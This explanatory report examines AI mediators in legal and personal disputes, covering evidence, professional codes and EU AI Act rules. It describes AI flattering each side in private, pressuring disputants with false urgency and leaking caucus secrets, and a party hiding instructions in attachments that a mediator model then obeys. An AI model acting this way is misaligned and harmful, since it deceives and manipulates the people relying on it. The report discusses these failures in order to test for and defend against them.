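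A party can also submit large amounts of one-sided material. Anthropic lists "a flood of one-sided detail" among the ways users push Claude into sycophantic answers, and anyone with a chatbot can now produce 50 pages of it in minutes. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that social pressure can sway a model that has to weigh the views of several others. The paper studied groups of AI agents, but a mediator also has to weigh competing accounts.

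Researchers can easily test whether the length of an account affects the terms a mediator proposes. They can pad one side's account with repetition that adds no facts, then do the same to the other side's, and see whether the terms change. One defence is to reduce each account to a short list of claims, with the evidence for each, before the mediator reads it. A strict page limit would be simpler, but it could hurt someone with a complicated case.

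Inserting instructions is a more direct attack. A language model receives both its developer's instructions and the parties' documents as text, and it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. A party could hide such a sentence in an attachment where a person wouldn't notice it. Researchers have already written such sentences for group deliberation.

Caucuses make this attack harder to catch because the confidentiality that protects honest parties also keeps the other side from reading a document and objecting to it. A developer could have a separate model extract the facts, so that the model proposing terms never reads the original documents, although an attacker may then try to fool the extraction model. A good test would let testers change their attacks after each failure, because a mediator that resists a fixed list of known tricks may still fail against new ones.

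Large organisations have a further advantage. A landlord with hundreds of tenants could rehearse against a copy of the same model thousands of times and keep the wording that gets the best terms, which nobody can do with a human mediator. Keeping the mediator's instructions secret would make rehearsal less accurate, but it would also stop tenants and independent auditors from checking how the mediator works.

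### Testing human mediators in the same way

Human mediators have biases of their own, such as the sympathy for Britain that Kydd blamed for Haig's failure. Professionals also tell people they are right, though in Bergen and Kraus's study they did so about half as often as the first version of the AI.

It is harder to say how human mediators would do on these tests. ELEPHANT assumes a person would back only one side of a conflict, but it didn't ask the same people to judge both versions. Someone who read both would probably recognise the story and try to be consistent.

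A swap test with professionals would therefore have to show each mediator only one version of a dispute. This takes many more judgments, because mediators differ from one another as well as reacting to the names. If their proposals for the same dispute have a standard deviation of $300, detecting a $50 bias takes about

n = 7.84 × (300² + 300²) / 50² ≈ 560 proposals per version

Each professional could write proposals for many different disputes, so the test wouldn't need 560 people per version. But it would still cost far more than testing an AI, and an AI's bias is easier to find and probably easier to correct. A $50 bias in an AI's proposals is worth fixing, but it isn't a reason to prefer a human mediator without a comparable figure for professionals.

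## Use in actual disputes and the rules that apply

AI is already used in many real disputes, mostly to assist a human mediator or privately advise one side. No court or company appears to have published a careful comparison of a language model with human mediators in real disputes. The evidence comes mainly from older software for routine complaints, reports of single cases, and lawyers' accounts of clients who consult chatbots.

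### Automated dispute resolution before chatbots

Online marketplaces automated dispute handling long before language models could hold a conversation. By 2014, eBay was handling more than 90% of its 60 million disputes a year without human involvement, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2024). That is far more than human mediators could take on. A dispute might count as handled because the buyer gave up or because eBay decided it, so the figure isn't a settlement rate.

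Two older programs for divorcing couples propose terms in different ways. With Family Winner, each spouse lists items of property and how much they value each one, and the program suggests a division. The couple can accept it or rank the items they still disagree about. The method looks for joint gains, like the trade between a refund and a bad review. Split-Up considers 94 factors and bases its suggestions on the results of earlier cases, which is closer to what an evaluative mediator does.

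A better language model wouldn't necessarily fix the weaknesses of either program. A spouse who is used to giving way may tell Family Winner that the house matters little to them, and Split-Up may repeat any unfairness in the earlier cases. Colorado Lawyer cites researchers who concluded that such programs don't deal adequately with fairness.

In late 2023, Colorado's courts were developing an online tool for small claims that kept a facilitative mediator. Its main benefit was that the parties could take part at different times without travelling to a courthouse.

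### Mediators who use AI

The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room*, published in June 2026, describes a dispute over three highway contracts. The contractor claimed more than $34 million for delays, labour, materials and other costs. Talks had stalled for over a year, and the two sides had produced more than 60,000 pages of documents.

The mediator used AI to find overlapping factual claims, the most valuable disputed items, and points on which the sides were closer than they sounded. The mediator then prepared up to ten questions for each side from this analysis. Both sides could amend their questions before answering them in writing. The dispute settled for $20 million after two days of mediation.

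At two minutes a page, a person would need 2,000 hours to read that many documents, so the AI probably saved a lot of work. It's much harder to say whether it caused the settlement. The written questions might have worked just as well if junior lawyers had prepared them, and after a year of stalemate both sides may have been ready to compromise. The association also provides mediation services, so it has a reason to choose a flattering example.

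Selection alone can produce many such stories. Suppose 100 mediators each use a tool that has no effect in one case, and half of the cases settle anyway. Fifty mediators then have a success to write about, and the other 50 will probably write nothing. A list of every case in which mediators used the tool would be more informative, though it would still need a comparison with similar cases without the tool.

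In Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, the developer of Claudius ADR, an experimental service, describes giving a language model the documents from 12 anonymised disputes. The model summarised each dispute, listed the possible results of a trial, estimated their probabilities and calculated an expected value. It then proposed a settlement, which was within 10% of the actual one in all 12 disputes.

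To see how the calculation works, suppose a claimant wants $200,000. The model estimates a 50% chance of winning all of it, a 20% chance of winning half and a 30% chance of winning nothing. The expected value is

0.5 × $200,000 + 0.2 × $100,000 + 0.3 × $0 = $120,000

If the model instead estimated the chances at 60%, 20% and 20%, the result would be $140,000. The arithmetic is easy, so the accuracy of the result depends almost entirely on the probabilities.

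The developer's result is impressive if it holds up, but the developer got it only after carefully adjusting the prompts. If the developer adjusted them on the same 12 disputes, the model might do worse on new ones. The test also needs to compare the model with a simple rule, such as halving the claim. That rule would have given $17 million in the highway dispute, 15% below the settlement. In Myer Sankary's dispute between a landlord and a guarantor, it would have given $275,000, the same figure ChatGPT suggested.

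Even a perfect prediction of the settlement may be an unfair proposal. If a claimant accepted too little because they had run out of money, a model that predicts the same figure also proposes too little. The developer's test also doesn't show whether the parties would have settled sooner if they had seen the predicted figure.

The American Arbitration Association also has a different kind of product, an AI Arbitrator. According to Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026), it analyses the claims and documents, applies legal reasoning and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and issues. Both parties must agree to use it, but the loser can't simply reject the result. Good awards would be evidence that AI can apply the law to documents, a skill useful to an evaluative mediator, but they would provide almost no evidence about whether AI can help angry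 people reach their own agreement.

### Private companies and public courts

Private companies provide much of the software that people use before a court hearing. *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a report by Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service in England and Wales. She found that the government and the courts service increasingly delegate digital and AI services to private providers, partly because of tight budgets and the poor results of a £1 billion court reform programme.

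Byrom looked at eight companies that a British government-backed tracker lists as providing family law services. Only three plausibly offered dispute resolution, and none of those was subject to legal services regulation. The competition authority had already opened an investigation into one of them over concerns that it was misleading consumers. The market is tiny, but these findings suggest that a separating couple can't assume that a company offering to resolve their dispute has a regulator.

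### Peace mediation

In wars, AI has so far been more useful for analysis than for talking to the parties. Hirblinger (2022), in *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, argues that mediators depend on being good sources of information, but armed conflicts now produce far more data than a team can read. AI can help analyse social media posts, maps and records of events, or sort the answers when mediators consult the public online. Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders have used it to sort such answers.

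Many peace mediators distrust the technology. Hirblinger mentions an account of talks in Geneva on the Iranian nuclear deal, where the organisers reportedly removed all non-essential technical equipment from the room to prevent leaks. The precaution is sensible because a foreign government could learn a lot from a mediator's chatbot history.

Hirblinger thinks people and machines should work together, because an AI's analysis is useful only if the parties and mediators accept it. Two governments that disagree about who broke a ceasefire may also disagree about an AI's account of the breach. Peace negotiations are also too few and too different from one another for a trial like the one proposed for small claims.

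### Disputants who bring their own chatbots

AI may currently influence more disputes by advising each side than by mediating. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, reported in November that more clients were asking AI for legal guidance before they started working with a lawyer. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 said that clients' AI use brings inaccurate or irrelevant case law into disputes. In Solicitors Journal's *AI impacts legal disputes during divorce*, British family lawyers say that chatbots give people mistaken ideas of what they are entitled to and prolong negotiations.

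In November 2026, the Family Mediation Council, which sets standards for family mediators, appealed to separating couples not to rely on chatbots for life-changing decisions (*FMC News Releases*). It says mediators across England and Wales are seeing more couples who have asked chatbots about parenting, money and property. Byrom warns that chatbots could turn "good-faith litigants into intransigent ones" and help domestic abusers produce convincing court documents in bulk.

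These accounts fit the earlier experiments on flattering chatbots, but lawyers and mediators don't see a representative sample. Couples who work out a fair parenting plan with a chatbot may never contact a professional, so lawyers are more likely to see couples whose chatbots made things worse. Lawyers also compete with chatbots for work, and clients had unrealistic expectations long before ChatGPT. To measure the effect, researchers could ask people about to begin mediation to estimate their chances in court, give a random half of them a chatbot for a week, then ask everyone again and compare how many in each group settle.

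### Whether people would accept an AI mediator

Surveys about AI and law often cover advice instead of mediation. WLEN's *Experts Warn Against Using AI for Divorce Guidance in Michigan* reports that in one survey, more than half of respondents in Michigan said they would consider using AI to guide them through a divorce. An adviser that helps one person is easier to accept than a mediator that also talks privately to their spouse.

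Mediation also needs two willing people. If 55% of people would accept an AI mediator and spouses' views were unrelated, both would accept it in only about 30% of couples (0.55 × 0.55). The figure would be higher if spouses tend to think alike, but could be lower because someone in a bitter dispute may reject whatever the other side suggests. A survey of individuals can't show which is true. People who say they would consider something also often don't do it.

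Claudius ADR's developer thought that most people wouldn't yet trust a settlement figure from an AI. The service therefore shows the parties a short summary first, then a more sophisticated analysis, and proposes a figure only after establishing its credibility. This gives people a chance to catch mistakes, but a good summary might also lead them to trust a bad figure, since a model can summarise a contract perfectly and still badly misjudge the chance of winning in court.

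### Professional codes and confidentiality

The American *Model Standards* for mediators protect self-determination, impartiality and confidentiality but have no rules specific to AI. The American Arbitration Association says that the organisations behind the standards are now reviewing them to address AI. For now, it advises mediators to tell the parties at the start which AI tools they will use, what data the tools will process and whether they will do more than administrative work. It also advises mediators to check every output before relying on it.

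The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) gives family mediators similar advice. They need their clients' consent to use a tool or store data in it, and should consider whether the tool might make them appear biased. They should also check that it is still suitable after each update. A mediator who tests a chatbot in January may be using quite a different model by June.

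The International Council for Online Dispute Resolution's standards also address inequality between the parties, including the advantage a party gains from having more advanced tools than the other side. This matters to a tenant whose landlord can pay for a better AI, but a mediator may have no way of knowing what each side uses at home.

All this advice assumes a human mediator who can check the AI's work. If the AI mediates alone, nobody reads its messages before the parties do. A company could have a person review each message, but that would take away much of the time and money saved by using AI.

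AI also makes confidentiality harder to protect. A human mediator might leave a caucus with a page of notes, whereas an AI mediator's provider may store every word. The American Arbitration Association says mediators should use only secure, vetted platforms that guarantee not to train outside models on the parties' data. Such a guarantee protects the parties' secrets from outsiders, but an AI mediator could still reveal one party's secrets to the other.

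The parties can cause leaks too. In December 2026, Kim warned in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* that companies preparing for mediation may paste case files, trade secrets and settlement proposals into commercial chatbots. They could expose both sides' information and might accidentally waive the legal privilege that protects communications with their lawyers. The parties should agree before the first session on which tools each may use, because a mediator's precautions can't protect a document that someone has already uploaded elsewhere.

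### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act is the most important AI-specific law here. It places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. One is helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a case. The same entry covers systems intended "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", meaning the resolution of disputes outside court.

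In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to read this. According to Aceris Law, the draft names mediation as a form of alternative dispute resolution and sets two conditions for a system to be high-risk:

- A dispute resolution body is meant to use it in proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.
- Its purpose is to help that body research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts.

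An arbitrator's award clearly has legal effects, because it is binding and courts can enforce it. The legal effects of mediation are less clear, because a signed settlement is usually a binding contract, but the parties create it themselves and can leave without signing one.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that tools for the parties and their lawyers fall outside the part of the entry that covers courts, because these people don't act on a court's behalf. The same reasoning should apply outside court. The table applies the draft guidelines to several kinds of system.

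| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts an arbitrator's award from the facts and the law | Probably |
| Mediates for a dispute resolution body, predicts the judgment and proposes terms | Arguable |
| Mediates for the same body, but only asks questions and restates what people say | Probably not |
| Transcribes sessions or puts documents in order | Probably not |
| Advises one party | Probably not |

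Whether an AI mediator is classed as high-risk depends on whether it analyses the law, not on whether it tries to persuade. A mediator that tells a tenant what a judge would probably award may be high-risk, while one that keeps urging tired tenants to compromise may not be if it never mentions the law.

A system on the list is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The Commission says this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their behaviour. An AI mediator that estimates how soon a tenant will give in might well be profiling that tenant.

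Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Records could be especially valuable in mediation, because an investigator could use them to compare what the AI told each side in private. But these duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, partly because the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow were late.

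It is also unclear who will be responsible. In July 2026, sixteen arbitration institutions told the Commission that its draft risked placing duties on them, even though they only administer cases and the arbitrators decide them. A company whose AI mediates alone would find it harder to make this argument, because it has no human mediator to pass the responsibility to.

### The ban on manipulation

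The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 5 prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when they materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

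An AI mediator that invents a deadline to make a frightened parent sign away time with a child could plausibly meet all these conditions. The tenant in the earlier example, who accepts a settlement worth $200 less than refusing it, has a weaker case because the loss may not count as significant harm. Small claims are a sensible place to start because the stakes are low, but for the same reason the ban may protect people least there. A regulator could try to add up the losses of thousands of tenants, but it would first have to discover the pattern.

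Manipulation would be hard to prove even in a serious case, because disputants may not notice it. A regulator would need the full transcripts, and probably a comparison with similar disputes in which the AI behaved differently.

Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This prohibits a company from passing off its AI mediator as a person. However, knowing that the mediator is an AI doesn't tell a tenant whether its developer trained it to maximise settlements.

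### Developers' own rules

AI developers also set rules for their models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. In it, the company asks Claude to influence people only through legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they aren't supposed to be able to make it manipulate users against the users' interests, for example through false urgency.

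Unlike the EU's ban, this rule has no threshold for significant harm, so it covers the tenant who loses $200. But it describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and training doesn't always succeed. The rule is also harder to apply in mediation, where two users have opposing interests. Urging the landlord to pay more helps the tenant, so the model has to judge whether its methods are fair and can't just serve the user it is talking to. A company that finds such rules inconvenient could also retrain an open model instead.

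### What the operator still decides

The operator is the company, court or mediator that offers the AI to the parties. Much of the parties' protection depends on the operator's choices, as the table shows.

| Risk | Closest existing rule | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reveals a secret from caucus | Mediators' duty of confidentiality | Whether to accept that duty if no human mediator is involved |
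| The AI flatters each side in private | Mediators' duty of impartiality | Whether to test for flattery |
| The company earns more when disputes settle | The *Model Standards*' advice against such fees | How to charge, and what to reward in training |
| The AI pressures people into slightly bad deals | Developers' policies, and the EU ban if the harm is significant | Whether to measure what each side gains |
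| One party games the AI | Contract and fraud law, in some cases | How to check claims and documents |

A court that hires a private company could fill many of these gaps through the contract. It could refuse to pay per settlement, require the company to keep private transcripts for an independent auditor, and adopt the safeguards suggested for trials, such as giving parties a week to cancel an agreement and reporting results separately for weaker parties. Two flatmates who use a chatbot on their own have no such contract and depend on whatever safeguards the developer has built in.
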